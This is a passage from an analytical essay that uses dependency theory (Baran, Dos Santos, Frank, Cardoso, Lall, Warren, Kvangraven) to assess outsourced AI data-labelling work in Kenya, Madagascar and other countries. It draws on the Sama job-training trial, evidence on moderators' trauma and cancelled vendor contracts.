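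Former annotators could also start their own firms. Labelling needs little equipment, but a new vendor has to find a client and pay its workers before the client pays. In Madagascar, a shortage of capital held back many would-be entrepreneurs. Clients may also prefer weak suppliers. Tubaro and colleagues cite research on other industries in which leading companies encouraged competition among suppliers, which kept prices low and stopped the suppliers from moving into better-paid work. They also cite evidence that platforms' management systems limit what workers can learn. Low productivity may therefore be partly a result of badly paid work as well as a cause of it.

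The most valuable linkage would be a local AI industry. A Kenyan company that wanted to build speech recognition for Swahili would need people who can write labelling guidelines, settle doubtful cases and spot careless work, and a former quality analyst at Sama could do all of this. The company couldn't use the labels she made at Sama, because those belong to the client. Unless such companies exist, she can't sell her skills locally. Baran made the same point about power stations, which could make a factory cheaper to run without bringing it customers.

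Madagascar offers the best evidence against Baran. Its companies added data work to the call centres, remote sales and data entry that they already sold abroad, so one export service led to another. The country's computing exports grew by 65% between 2005 and 2019. But the sector made up only about 3% of the economy, and its newer work was still routine and done for foreign clients. The fifth condition therefore seems to hold so far. A better test would be to follow annotators for several years after they leave the job, to see who employs them and how many become employers.

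The Kenyan bill contains a rough version of this test. Before issuing an investment certificate to a foreign investor, the investment authority would have to consider how far the investment creates jobs for Kenyans, brings them new skills or technology, and contributes to public revenue. It could also consider local purchases. A labelling vendor would easily meet the jobs requirement. The bill sets no minimum for the others, so a few days of training and the tax on workers' wages might be enough.

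### Old colonial ties and new ones

The buyers of annotation are sometimes in the country that once ruled the annotators. The four-country study is the best test of whether the whole trade repeats colonialism, because it extends beyond the English-speaking world. Casilli, Tubaro and their co-authors collected questionnaires and interviews in France and three poorer countries between 2018 and 2023.

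| Country | Questionnaires | Who does the work |
|---|---:|---|
| Venezuela | 283 | Two thirds are men, and three quarters rely on it as their main income |
| Brazil | 477 | Almost two thirds are women, and about one third rely on it alone |
| Madagascar | 296 | Over two thirds are men, and most work for small local firms |
| France | 909 | Mostly women, and over two thirds use it to supplement other income |

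Casilli and colleagues conclude that AI companies find cheap labour wherever people are at a disadvantage, though the disadvantage differs between countries. In Venezuela, an economic collapse affected nearly everyone. In Brazil, the work attracted poorer people, whose family income was about 30% below the national average, and many of the women had children to look after. Data work was also badly paid in France, a rich country, where more than one in five of the workers lived below the poverty line.

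They deny that the trade simply reproduces older forms of imperial domination. The exception is the relationship between French AI companies and French-speaking Africa, which they see as a direct copy of the colonial pattern. Latin America now works mainly for the United States rather than for Spain or Portugal. They call this a "Digital Monroe Doctrine", after the nineteenth-century American policy of keeping European powers out of the region. Africa's links with China are even newer.

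This evidence shows more clearly who does the work than who gains from it. The researchers found many of their participants through particular platforms, which may not be typical, and their map of the trade shows its routes but not how much money or work moves along each one. Even the French exception is only partly colonial in Baran's sense, because the Malagasy firms often have local owners. Kenya fits the colonial pattern less well, because Britain ruled it until 1963 but the buyers in its best-documented labelling contracts are American and Chinese.

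## Whether the host country gives anything up

If a host country gives up nothing by doing annotation work, it matters much less that some of the proceeds go to California or Paris. Baran's seventh condition is that an industry uses up something the country can't replace or displaces a better alternative. Defenders of foreign investment denied this, and their argument fits data labelling better than it fitted mines or plantations.

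### The argument that nothing is lost

Applied to annotation, the defence has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Without foreign contracts, the income from annotation would not exist.
2. Workers take these jobs because they prefer them to their alternatives.
3. The work uses up nothing that the country could have put to better use.
4. The profits that vendors send abroad therefore cost the country nothing.

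Defenders usually leave out the third premise, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it. Suppose a woman in Nairobi earns $2 an hour as a labeller. Otherwise she would have opened a repair shop, earned $1 an hour from it, and paid two people who are now unemployed a total of $3 an hour. She is right to prefer labelling, but Kenyans earn $2 an hour in total instead of $4.

### Baran's reply

Baran accepted that a mine nobody had dug would yield no profits to send abroad, but he thought the country might later have opened it itself. In his view, this defence of foreign investment works only if the investment does not affect how the rest of the economy develops, and he thought Japan showed that it does.

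Japan had few minerals and offered a poor market, and the Western powers were too busy elsewhere and too jealous of one another to colonise it. After the revolution of 1868, its government built railways, shipyards and factories, then sold its model factories to private owners for 15 to 30% of their cost. Baran stressed that it took a lot of public money to move merchants out of trade and moneylending. Much of that money came from peasants, whose share of the harvest fell from 39% to 32%. The surplus stayed in Japan, but its development was very hard on many of the people who paid for it.

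Baran also argued that plantations destroyed the land they used. In north-eastern Brazil, sugar growers cleared a fertile region rich in fruit trees, and it became one of the hungriest parts of the continent. In Egypt, cotton and sugar took much of the irrigated land. *A Morphology of Backwardness* (Baran, 1982), a posthumous reprint from his book, cites the nutrition writer Josué de Castro's remark that Japan had practically no soil erosion, although erosion plagued the colonies. Extracted minerals aren't replaced either, and Venezuelans worried enough about this to adopt the slogan "sow the oil".

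His last point was that many workers had never chosen these jobs. Colonial employers used long contracts that made quitting a crime, and the Dutch East Indies kept this system until 1940. In Latin America, employers often held workers through debt. A worker's staying in a mine doesn't show that he prefers it to his village if he would be imprisoned for leaving.

In 1951 the economist A. N. McLeod proposed a strict test for critics of foreign investment, who had to show that it left people with lower incomes than they would otherwise have had. Baran thought critics could easily show this for everyone except local merchants, but it is much harder to show for annotation.

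### Which parts carry over

Annotation takes no farmland and uses up no ore. A country can leave ore in the ground and sell it in twenty years, but it can't store a jobless graduate's working hours until it has a better use for them. It therefore loses less by selling those hours cheaply now than by selling ore cheaply.

The comparison with coercion holds in only a few cases. Most Kenyan annotators can leave for a better job, though they may not find one. The closest parallel is the case of migrants who moderated Facebook posts for Sama. According to The Citizen's *PTSD, depression and anxiety*, they allege that Sama and Meta brought them to Kenya on business visas instead of work permits, and that they had to share dormitories with strangers. They want a court to declare this human trafficking for forced labour. The allegations concern content moderation, but a migrant annotator who needed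 her employer's help to stay in the country would also find it hard to quit.

Two of Baran's objections remain. Some annotation might harm the people who do it, as plantations damaged soil, or draw graduates away from work that would benefit the country more.

### The Sama trial

The best evidence for the defence is a randomised trial of Sama's programmes. Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft (2021), in *Evaluating Sama’s Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya*, followed 1,115 applicants to the company's training course. The applicants, who needed a high school certificate and good English, were 24 on average, and about 60% had no work.

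The researchers divided the participants at random into three groups. The comparison group of 281 received nothing. Another 286 took a ten-day course in digital skills but could not apply to Sama afterwards. The remaining 548 took the course and could then apply for jobs such as tagging images at Sama's Nairobi centre. The researchers surveyed everyone by phone after about 16 months and again after about two and a half years.

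The table gives the results of the final survey. The figures for the two trained groups are the comparison group's average plus the estimated effect of the programme.

| | Comparison group | Training only | Training and job referral |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Monthly earnings, shillings | 13,440 | 15,474 | 18,413 |
| Hours worked per week | 27.3 | 28.0 | 33.4 |
| Unemployed | 30% | 29% | 20% |
| In a salaried job | 32% | 39% | 63% |
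| Self-employed | 38% | 32% | 16% |

People with a job referral earned 37% more than the comparison group. They also worked 22% more hours, so their hourly earnings were only about 12% higher. Most of the gain came from having more work, which fits the defence's account of people who had too little work. The earnings gain was 60% for women and 26% for men. The table shows no statistically significant differences between the training-only and comparison groups.

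Only half of the referral group ever worked at Sama, so these averages understate what a job there was worth. For those who got one, the researchers estimated the effect of the job itself, apart from the training, at about 8,400 shillings a month after 16 months. By the final survey the estimate had fallen to about 4,900, with a margin of error that included zero. The earlier estimate is clearer, but Sama's workers were hard to reach by phone, and the referral group's response rate in that survey was about 29 percentage points below the comparison group's.

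The pandemic also affected the results. About a fifth of the final interviews took place after Kenya introduced its first restrictions in March 2020, when Sama's staff could work from home and many other people lost income. Among people interviewed before then, the referral group's advantage was 27%.

Some of the extra money may have added to Kenya's actual surplus. People with a referral were 11 percentage points more likely to have savings, and they reported saving about 7,700 shillings more. The amount is weak evidence, because only 342 people gave one. People with a referral also received about 1,000 shillings a month less in transfers from relatives and the government, so part of the benefit went to those who had been supporting them.

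The trial is good evidence that Sama's programme helped the people it reached. It is much weaker evidence about safety annotation, because the trial began in 2017 and ended before Sama's labellers read abusive text for OpenAI. Sama was also an unusual employer. It practised "impact sourcing", hiring disadvantaged people for outsourced work to reduce poverty, and it began as a non-profit before becoming a company.

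The trial also can't settle Baran's question about how a country might otherwise have developed, because all three groups lived in Kenya with the same industries and government. A randomised trial among copper miners in 1950 might have found that they earned more than their neighbours, and Baran could have accepted that result without changing his view of the mine's effect on the country.

### Pay compared with other work

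Whether Sama paid well depends on which minimum wage its pay is compared with. Atkin and colleagues put its average monthly package at $301, including benefits, and describe this as about 2.5 times the formal minimum wage, which implies a minimum of around $120 a month. But Perrigo gave the legal minimum for a Nairobi receptionist as $1.52 an hour, which over 22 nine-hour shifts comes to about $301, the same as Sama's package. The figures come from slightly different years.

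The earnings of similar people elsewhere are a better benchmark. Assuming the unemployed members of the comparison group earned nothing, those with work averaged about 19,200 shillings a month. The agents who labelled text for OpenAI had a basic salary of 21,000 shillings, only 9% more, and inflation in the intervening years would have reduced that advantage. A Sama job was thus a big improvement for someone without work but a small one for someone with a typical job.

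Pay that is better than the alternatives can still be too low to live on, as it was for most of the Kenyan annotators WageIndicator surveyed. For *The poverty of ethical AI* (2023), Muldoon, Cant and colleagues visited three Sama centres in Kenya and Uganda in April and May of that year as part of the Fairwork project. They found low wages, insecure work, strict discipline, and gender-based exploitation and harassment. They report that Sama made numerous changes after seeing their preliminary findings. Their study doesn't contradict the trial, because they had no comparison group and asked whether the jobs were decent, not whether people would be worse off without them.

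The trial is a poor guide to what university graduates give up, because its applicants needed only a high school certificate, while most of WageIndicator's respondents had a bachelor's degree. In a strong labour market, a graduate labelling video would be giving up a much better salary, but good jobs are scarce in Kenya. J-PAL's *The Impact of Tech-Training and Job Referrals for Youth in Kenya* reports that in late 2019 unemployment was 16% among jobseekers aged 20 to 24, compared with 5.3% overall, and that informal jobs made up 83.6% of employment in 2018. Many graduates may therefore be choosing between labelling and selling things on the street.

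### Evidence of psychological harm

The people in the trial who received job referrals became about half a point more satisfied with their lives on a scale from 0 to 10. Workers who handled violent or sexual material describe very different experiences.

The most direct evidence about safety annotation comes from four Sama employees who worked on OpenAI's project and spoke to Perrigo. All four said the work had left them mentally scarred, and one had recurring visions after reading a description of sexual abuse. They said counselling sessions didn't help and were rare because of pressure to work faster. Sama replied that workers could see licensed therapists at any time, individually or in groups. Four people out of about three dozen are too few to show how common such injuries were, especially since those who suffered most may have been the most willing to talk.

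The medical evidence concerns content moderators, who decide whether posts should stay on a social network. Ian Kanyanya, the head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, examined 140 of the 185 moderators who are suing Meta and Sama. In an affidavit supporting their case, he wrote that many were still in a precarious emotional state about a year after stopping the work. The moderators told him they had reviewed graphic material for eight hours at a stretch, and sometimes ten. According to The Citizen, many cried during the examinations.

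Stockwell (2024), in *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say*, reports that Kanyanya diagnosed more than 140 people with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) or other conditions, and that a law firm filed his reports in court on 4 December 2024. Nearly everyone he examined therefore seems to have received a diagnosis. The Standard's *The human cost of keeping social media clean* describes the PTSD as severe and lists generalised anxiety disorder and major depressive disorder among the diagnoses.

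This doesn't mean that nearly every moderator became ill. Kanyanya's patients had already joined a lawsuit over their mental health, and people who were well had less reason to join. He was also giving evidence for their side. But the number is too large to dismiss. If 500 people had done this work in Nairobi over the years, and everyone he didn't examine was healthy, the 140 would still be 28% of the total.

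It is harder to tell how much of the illness the work caused. The Christian Science Monitor's *'They should care about us'* describes a former journalist, Gebrekidan, who had fled a war and then had to watch war footage as a moderator. Her earlier experiences and the loss of her job may both have made her more vulnerable. She had no income or permanent home when she spoke to reporters. A study that compared moderators with migrants of similar backgrounds in other jobs could separate these causes. The content was still probably a major cause for many moderators, since their flashbacks and nightmares were about particular posts.

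Safety annotators can see much of the same material as moderators, but Sama's labellers mostly read text for OpenAI on a project that lasted a few months, whereas some moderators watched videos for years. Reading may be less harmful than watching, though the four labellers' accounts show that it can still do damage. Many other annotators never see anything disturbing. For someone who outlines pedestrians for a self-driving car, boredom and sore eyes are probably greater risks. The moderators' diagnoses are a reason to expect injuries among people who label abuse, but they aren't enough to estimate the injury rate among safety annotators, let alone across the industry.

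These cases also weaken the argument from choice. Gebrekidan was grateful when she got the job, but her gratitude quickly disappeared. Kanyanya reported that recruiters had looked for young people from marginalised areas, and that many of them first saw sexual content in the posts. A worker's decision to take a job shows what she expected of it. If she couldn't have known what the work would do to her, her decision is weak evidence that the job left her better off.

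A confidentiality agreement may also make it difficult for a worker to leave. An annotator who can't name her client or describe her project has little to put in a job application, and she may be afraid to explain to a doctor why she is ill. This doesn't always seem to hold people back. In the trial, former Sama employees earned considerably more than the comparison group by the final survey, though Sama had selected them and they might have done well anyway. Agreements about graphic material could be a greater obstacle than those about street photographs.

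### Injury and exhausted soil

A plantation that wears out its soil can report a profit because the price of its sugar doesn't include the cost of the damage. The price of labelling can leave out psychological injury in the same way. If a labeller becomes too ill to work, the vendor and developer keep the labels, while she, her family and perhaps a public hospital bear the cost. Gebrekidan could no longer bring herself to write, so whichever country she might have worked in next has lost a journalist, at least for a time.

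Baran made a similar argument about health. He quoted de Castro's finding that workers in Equatorial Africa showed signs of dietary deficiency more often after they began working for the colonisers than before, even though their employers gave them more food. A job can therefore improve the part of a worker's life that an employer pays for while making the rest of it worse.

Whether injury outweighs the gain from the work depends mainly on how common injury is. Suppose labelling graphic text raises a worker's earnings by 5,000 shillings a month for two years, or 120,000 in total, and an injured worker loses 15,000 a month for three years, or 540,000 in total.

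| Workers injured | Average loss per worker | Average net gain per worker |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 50 | 10,800 | 109,200 |
| 1 in 10 | 54,000 | 66,000 |
| 1 in 5 | 108,000 | 12,000 |
| 1 in 4 | 135,000 | −15,000 |

The table counts only lost earnings, so it leaves out the cost of treatment and the suffering. With these numbers, the work makes the country poorer if more than about 22% of workers are injured. Nobody has measured the injury rate for safety annotators, and it could be well below 22%.

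Compensation would change who bears the loss. A planter who pays for fertiliser has to cover the cost in the price of his crop, and a developer that paid for treatment and lost earnings would likewise have to count injury as a cost of its model. In 2023 a Kenyan court ordered the companies in the moderators' case to provide proper medical, psychiatric and psychological care, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The moderators are also asking for 50 million shillings each for mental distress. For 185 people, that comes to about $71 million, some 18 times the value of Sama's $3.9 million contract with Facebook, though a judge may award far less.

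Uncompensated injury is therefore a counterpart to exhausted soil, but only in the part of the trade that handles disturbing material. The known harm is also smaller, since sugar impoverished a whole region of Brazil for generations, whereas the known injuries in Kenya affect hundreds of people, some of whom may recover. Developers could prevent many of these injuries at modest cost by shortening shifts, paying for independent care and using models to screen out the worst material.

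### What else the workers might have done

The Sama trial provides some evidence that labelling displaces other work. The share of people in salaried jobs was 32 percentage points higher in the referral group than in the comparison group. Self-employment was 22 points lower and unemployment 10 points lower. So about two thirds of the people who moved into salaried work would otherwise have worked for themselves, and a third would have been unemployed. The share of people running what the researchers classed as a business fell from about 10% to 4%.

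Some of the workers' income from labelling replaced income they would have earned anyway, so the first premise of the defence is too simple. But most small traders never employ anyone, and if one of them takes a job at Sama, another can serve her customers, so their move into labelling doesn't show that Kenya lost a generation of manufacturers.

Trials that helped people start businesses give mixed results. *A Firm of One's Own* (2024) tested two kinds of help for young women in Nairobi: a cash grant, and a combination of training, equipment and mentoring. Both led more women to work for themselves, an effect that lasted six years, but their income gains disappeared over time. In Ethiopia, Blattman, Dercon and Franklin (2018) compared a $300 grant and business training with the offer of an industrial job. After a year, people who had received the grant earned a third more than those who had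 received neither. Money for a small business can help for a while, but these studies don't show that self-employment is a better long-term path than a job at Sama.

The industry may also draw people away from other work without hiring them. After 16 months, the training-only group in the Sama trial earned less than the comparison group on one of the two earnings measures. Fewer of them worked in shops and transport, and the researchers think some were holding out for digital jobs that didn't come. The men eventually took other work and recovered, but the women showed no clear recovery. A government that promises young people a future in outsourcing could have the same effect on a much larger scale.

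To test whether annotation holds back local firms, researchers could offer some graduates labelling jobs and others the same amount of money to start a business, then follow both groups for ten years. They would need to measure both the graduates' earnings and the number of people they went on to employ. They could also check whether local software companies struggle to hire, or have to raise salaries, when a large vendor opens nearby. With so many young Kenyans out of work, a vendor with 3,000 employees probably has little effect on hiring or salaries at software companies in Nairobi. The effect could be larger in a small city where the vendor hired most of the people with computing skills.

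Even these tests would leave out the largest alternative Baran had in mind, a government that used its money and power to build industry. Kenya could give tax relief to companies that make software or medicines instead of those that sell data labels, but it could do this while annotation continued. Japan needed to keep control of its surplus to industrialise, whereas labelling contracts involve far too little money and too few workers to stop a determined government from building industry.

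### Better than nothing, fair, and good for development

Annotation jobs can be both better than nothing and unfair, but disputes about them often go wrong because one side argues the first point and the other replies with the second. Suppose a labeller could earn 80 cents an hour elsewhere, a vendor pays her $1.30, and the developer would have paid enough for her to earn $5. She is 50 cents an hour better off, but most of the possible gain went to other people. Whether that is fair depends on how she, the vendor and the developer ought to share the gain and on who bears the risk of injury, and her decision to take the job can't settle either question.

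Fair pay wouldn't make the work good for development. If the vendor paid a labeller $5 and she spent it all on imported goods, she would be much better off, but Kenya would have no more factories or skilled engineers than before. Japan, by contrast, industrialised while its government treated poor peasants unfairly by taking an enormous amount from them.

The evidence supports the view that most annotation jobs are better than nothing. Kenya would probably have been poorer without them, so the seventh condition fails for ordinary labelling. It may hold for graphic safety annotation if injuries are common and companies leave workers to bear the cost. The gains can also be brief, as they were for the Sama workers who lost their jobs in April 2026.

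## Whether the arrangement is dependent in the sense of dependency theory

In April 2026, more than 1,000 people in Nairobi lost their jobs because of a decision by Meta in California, over which Kenyans had little say. Those workers depended on Meta in the everyday sense. Dependency theorists made the larger claim that decisions and growth in one economy shape the development of another, and a cancelled contract is only partial evidence for that.

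### What dependence means

Later writers usually quote the definition of dependence by the Brazilian economist Theotonio Dos Santos. In *The Structure of Dependence*, Dos Santos (1970) started from the fact that any two economies that trade affect each other. He called one dependent if it can expand only "as a reflection" of the other's expansion, while the other can grow on its own. The effect on the dependent country can be good or bad in the short run, so a country can be dependent and still grow.

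Dos Santos described three successive forms of dependence. In the first, colonial powers monopolised trade, land and labour. In the second, which began in the late nineteenth century and is the form Baran mostly described, foreign investors built up mines and plantations for export. In the third, after the Second World War, multinational companies began to make goods inside poor countries for local customers but kept control of the patents and machinery. Annotation shares features with the second and third forms. Annotators work for export, as miners did, but foreigners control technology rather than land.

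Andre Gunder Frank, who brought these ideas to many American readers, described a chain of metropolises and satellites in *The Development of Underdevelopment* (1966). A rich country drew surplus from a poor one, and the poor country's main city drew surplus from its own provinces. Frank thought Brazil was perhaps the clearest case. The Northeast, the interior of Minas Gerais and the North each prospered for a time as exporters. When their markets or productivity declined, investors lost interest and the regions sank into the poverty Frank saw in the 1960s. He concluded that satellites could develop only by breaking most of their ties to the metropolis.

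In *Dependency*, the economist Gabriel Palma (1978) objected that Frank's account was too mechanical. It made poverty in some countries a necessary result of growth in others, which left little room for local politics as an explanation. Palma preferred the work of Fernando Henrique Cardoso, a sociologist who later became president of Brazil, and the Chilean historian Enzo Faletto.

Cardoso and Faletto distinguished enclaves from export economies under local control. In an enclave, foreign companies own the mine or plantation, so profits build up abroad and the host country gets mainly wages and taxes. Where local people own the export business, as coffee planters did in Brazil, profits build up at home, and local groups fight over how to use them. Such a country can still be dependent, because foreign demand limits its growth, but it has more room to develop.

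Sama's Nairobi office is closer to an enclave, because an American company owns it. The small Malagasy firms that label data for French start-ups are closer to Brazil's coffee estates, although their owners have far less money and power than the planters had.

Cardoso and Faletto also argued that dependence rests on interests that local groups share with foreign companies. These groups can include part of the middle class and even some workers. Kenya's Data Labelers Association campaigns against low pay, but it shares an interest with foreign companies in one respect. After Meta left, its president told WageIndicator that the association was looking for new companies to set up in Kenya and create jobs.

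### Reliance in both directions

Developers rely on annotators too, so reliance alone can't make a country dependent. Hansen and Schulz (1981), in *Imperialism, Dependency, and Social Class*, accept that rich and poor countries may broadly depend on each other, but they say the dependency school's point is that the relationship is unequal. One way to see this inequality is to compare what each side would lose if the other withdrew.

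Two of Sama's contracts offer a test of dependence, because Sama ended one and its client ended the other. By its own account, Sama cancelled its work for OpenAI in 2022, eight months early. OpenAI carried on and released ChatGPT that November, while some of the labellers lost their jobs and most of the others lost their bonus. Four years later Meta ended its contract with Sama, and again labellers lost their jobs while the developer carried on.

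The OpenAI case isn't a perfect test, because OpenAI had already received about three quarters of the work by value. A developer that lost its only supplier of Swahili labels halfway through a project might suffer more. Even then, the labellers would lose their income, while the developer would have a worse product in one language.

### Who can end the work

Several large contracts have ended suddenly since 2024, and one platform has left Kenya. The figures for Appen and Scale AI come from Silva, and those for Sama come from WeeTracker's *Kenyan Data Workers Who Flagged Meta Smart Glasses Sex Videos Fired* (2026).

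| What happened | Importance of the client | Known effect on workers |
|---|---|---|
| Google ended its contract with Appen, 2024 | About 30% of Appen's revenue | At least 100 employees lost their jobs, and an unknown number of contractors lost work |
| Remotasks closed in Kenya, 2024 | Not applicable, since the platform itself left | Kenyans could no longer get work from it |
| Google and other clients left Scale AI, 2025 | Google alone was about 20% of revenue, or $150 million | 200 employees and 500 contractors lost their jobs |
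| Meta ended its contract with Sama, April 2026 | A multimillion-dollar contract | 1,108 people received six days' notice |

In February 2026, workers at Sama told Swedish newspapers that they had seen footage from Meta's smart glasses of people having sex and using the toilet. Grace, the Kenyan worker who trained Meta's AI on the night shift, told Arends that Meta emptied the work queues around midnight on the day the story appeared. Meta ended its contract with Sama less than two months later.

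The companies disagree about why Meta stopped using Sama. Meta told the BBC that Sama didn't meet its standards, while Sama said nobody had told it of any failure. A Kenyan workers' organisation said the real reason was that workers had spoken out. The timing can't settle the matter, because a scandal about private footage would give a client reason to change suppliers even if it had no wish to punish the workers. But under any of these explanations, nobody in Kenya has the power to keep the work there.

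Scale AI's clients left for a different reason. In June 2025 Meta announced that it would buy 49% of the company, and Google reportedly feared that Meta would learn about Google's plans and data. Scale AI told Silva that it was still independent and that no evidence linked the investment to its contributors' earnings or opportunities.

Baran's first condition, that foreigners control something production can't do without, therefore holds for most annotation. Foreigners control access to customers, and often the software as well. Most of Grace's work ran on Meta's own tools, so Sama couldn't have carried on without Meta even if it had found someone else to pay the wages. A Malagasy owner who loses his only French client is in much the same position. Large technology companies have also begun to buy stakes in their suppliers. Besides Scale AI, Silva counts at least nine vendors in which Amazon,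 Google, Meta, Microsoft or Nvidia has invested.

The threat of losing a client can affect a vendor as much as the loss itself. Silva found that one client sometimes supplies between 14% and 48% of a vendor's revenue. Suppose a vendor has revenue of $100 million a year and spends $90 million. If it loses a client that supplied 14% and doesn't cut spending, its $10 million profit becomes a $4 million loss. If the client supplied 48%, the loss is $38 million, and the vendor has to dismiss people quickly to survive. A client that size can expect to get a lower price if it asks for one. TELUS, a Canadian vendor, has named this as a business risk.

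Clients spread their risk across many vendors. Almost 500 companies sell data collection and labelling, so a client can usually find another. This is some comfort to workers, because much of the work continues elsewhere when a client drops a vendor. Google, for example, said it would move Appen's work to new suppliers. The number of jobs lost at one vendor therefore overstates the fall in annotation jobs worldwide, though the new jobs may be in another country.

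### Two differences from Baran's mines

Baran thought that when demand for a poor country's raw materials fell, the price dropped but output and employment stayed fairly steady. A mine still needs its miners when ore is cheap, so the owners bear most of the loss.

A fall in demand for labelling mainly reduces employment. Suppose a vendor with receipts of $100 million pays $60 million in wages, and its clients cancel a third of their orders. The price of an hour's labelling may stay the same, but the vendor needs a third fewer hours and can cut its wage bill by about $20 million. Most of the loss falls on the host country. A vendor has little reason to keep labellers on between client contracts, since it can't stockpile labels for clients who haven't yet written their instructions.

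The difference benefits the host country when demand rises. Higher ore prices mostly enriched Baran's mine owners, while more orders for labels mean more jobs in Nairobi. Annotation is therefore a less stable source of income than the mines Baran had in mind, but growth in the industry benefits more people. Baran's contrast was probably too sharp. In Frank's account of Brazil, whole export regions declined after their markets did, and the people who worked there are unlikely to have kept their jobs.

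The other difference is that a company that has spent years developing a mine or an oil field can't move it to another country when taxes go up, which is why Venezuela could demand half of the oil companies' profits in 1943. A labelling office contains computers and desks, and the valuable software runs elsewhere. If Kenya demanded half of a vendor's profits, the vendor's clients could send their next batch of work to Uganda or India.

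This makes the host country's position weaker than the one Baran described. He blamed governments for failing to use their power over foreign companies, but Kenya has less of that power. It can easily tax annotators' wages because most annotators can't leave, but it has trouble taxing the companies because they can move elsewhere. Silva warns that countries will weaken their labour protections to attract the work, and says that this has already happened in Kenya. The outsourcing bill is some evidence for her view, though as published it would also make vendors easier to sue.

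When a client moves labelling work to a new vendor, the vendor has to train people, and the early batches of labels are often poor. Work that needs Swahili speakers can move only to places where vendors can hire them. But six days' notice for 1,108 people suggests that Meta didn't expect the move to be very difficult.

### Does the same thing happen in rich countries?

The economist Sanjaya Lall agreed with much of what the dependency school believed, but his attempt to define dependence turned into a critique of the concept. *Dependence and Underdevelopment* (Lall, 1981) describes this critique as sympathetic. According to Palma, Lall thought a theory of dependence had to identify features of dependent economies that other economies lack and show that those features harm development. He thought the theories he examined did neither. Some were circular because they explained a country's poverty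 by its dependence and then counted every feature of poor countries as a sign of dependence.

Several cases from annotation in rich countries fit Lall's argument. Appen, an Australian company, suffered badly when it lost Google as a customer. In January 2026, workers in Dublin who trained AI for Meta through Covalen went on strike over pay, leave, redundancy terms and union recognition. Media reports in September 2025 said that GlobalLogic workers in the United States who improved Google's Gemini had lost their jobs after complaining about pay and conditions.

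American data workers also have low and irregular incomes. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* draws on a survey of 160 of them by AWU-CWA, a union of Google workers, and TechEquity, a campaign group. Their median pay was $15 an hour, and a quarter relied on public assistance. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, but only 30% said they were paid for time without tasks. People with complaints may have been more likely to answer a union's survey, but the answers are similar to what Kenyan annotators describe.

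Some AI developers also look dependent if the test is who suffers when the other side leaves. Anthropic spends more than half of its revenue on computing, has promised hundreds of billions of dollars to suppliers, and would find those suppliers much harder to replace than a labelling vendor. But California is not underdeveloped, so this test alone cannot show that a place is dependent in the sense of dependency theory.

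Even if annotators in poor countries are treated worse, that is a difference of degree, and Lall asked for a feature that other economies lack. Silva does cite good evidence of unequal treatment, from a Fairwork survey of online workers. It found substantially worse conditions in poorer countries even when people did the same tasks for the same client and performed as well or better.

A better candidate for that feature is what happens to workers after the contract ends. A rater in Ohio who loses her job can claim some public assistance and look for work in an economy with many other employers, while a Kenyan graduate often has neither option. But this may only describe poverty. To explain it as dependence, someone would have to show that other employers are so scarce because of Kenya's place in the world economy.

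Foreign control isn't distinctive either. The Covalen workers' client was American, and Ireland relies heavily on American companies for jobs and tax revenue, yet it is one of the richest countries in Europe. Anyone who calls Kenya dependent because foreigners make the decisions has to explain why foreign control did so much less harm in Ireland.

The case for calling annotation dependent is weaker on Lall's test of harm. Apart from injuries to people who handle graphic material, there is little sign that the industry has set back its host countries. Wider studies of dependence have mixed results. According to Palma, Thomas Weisskopf found that many "dependent" countries grew faster than others, while Christopher Chase-Dunn found that reliance on foreign investment held back growth. Palma distrusted such comparisons because they mix countries that are dependent in very different ways.

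### Warren's case for foreign capital

The Marxist Bill Warren is best known for arguing, against dependency theorists, that imperialism had spread capitalism to poor countries and that foreign investment helped them to industrialise. He gave much of his evidence on growth in *The Postwar Economic Experience of the Third World*, an essay from the late 1970s.

Warren's figures show growth in output per person accelerating in developing market economies, from 2.4% a year in the 1950s to 2.6% in the 1960s and 3.8% between 1970 and 1974. The rates in rich market economies over the same periods were 2.8%, 4.1% and 3.2%, so the poorer group was growing faster by the early 1970s. He also compared poor countries with the rich countries at the time they industrialised, when output per person in most of the rich countries had grown by between 1.4% and 2.3% a year.

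Warren thought it still made sense to study poor countries as a group, but he stressed how unevenly they had developed. His table of growth per person between 1960 and 1973 shows the range and includes several countries where annotators now work.

| Country | Yearly growth per person, 1960–73 |
|---|---:|
| South Korea | 7.1% |
| Malaysia | 3.9% |
| Kenya | 3.1% |
| United States | 3.1% |
| Philippines | 2.3% |
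| Venezuela | 2.0% |
| India | 1.3% |
| Madagascar | 0.3% |

These figures are strong evidence against the view that countries tied to the world market cannot grow. Palma, who was more sympathetic to dependency research, called it absurd to deny that capitalism was developing parts of Latin America. He pointed out that the pessimists had relied mainly on evidence from a recession between the mid-1950s and mid-1960s.

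But the figures don't show that foreign capital caused the growth. South Korea grew fastest of the countries in the table, and its government worked hard to keep industry under Korean control. India had little foreign investment and grew slowly, which fits Warren's argument better. To isolate the effect of foreign capital, he would have needed to compare countries that were otherwise alike.

Warren would argue that annotation vendors bring wages, office experience and contact with new technology, and that local capitalists will eventually emerge as a result. The Sama trial supports the first part, since people with a job referral were much more likely to have a salaried job. The second part has less support. Madagascar has local vendors, but most are small and still do routine work for foreign clients.

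### Kvangraven's reply

Kvangraven (2020), in *Beyond the Stereotype*, thinks that critics have attacked a simplified version of dependency theory, often Frank's. She treats it as a research programme, a family of theories that share a core but disagree about much else. The core has four parts:

- Researchers study a country's development as part of the history of the world economy.
- They try to explain why capitalism tends to widen the gaps between countries.
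- They look closely at what a country produces, with what technology and under whose ownership.
- They look for constraints that poorer economies face because of their position, such as a shortage of foreign currency.

On this version, a poor country can catch up but is unlikely to. Kvangraven accepts that some dependency writers argued in a circle, as Lall said, but replies that most did offer causes, namely how history had shaped a country's production and the constraints it faced from outside. Many would have agreed with Lall's two tests.

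South Korea is her hardest case, and she argues that it succeeded because it escaped the usual constraints. Japan, which ruled Korea until 1945, had included Korean businessmen in its industrial plans. Later the Korean government protected the home market and bought foreign licences so that Korean companies could own what they built. The country could import far more than it exported for many years because foreign governments had strategic reasons to finance it.

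Indonesia had less success. Manufacturing grew from about 9% of its output in 1960 to 24% in 2012, which appears to support Warren's argument. But Kvangraven attributes much of the boom in manufactured exports between 1980 and 1992 to Japanese companies that used Indonesia as a base and kept the advanced technology in Japan. By the mid-1990s, overproduction and competition from China and elsewhere were reducing export earnings.

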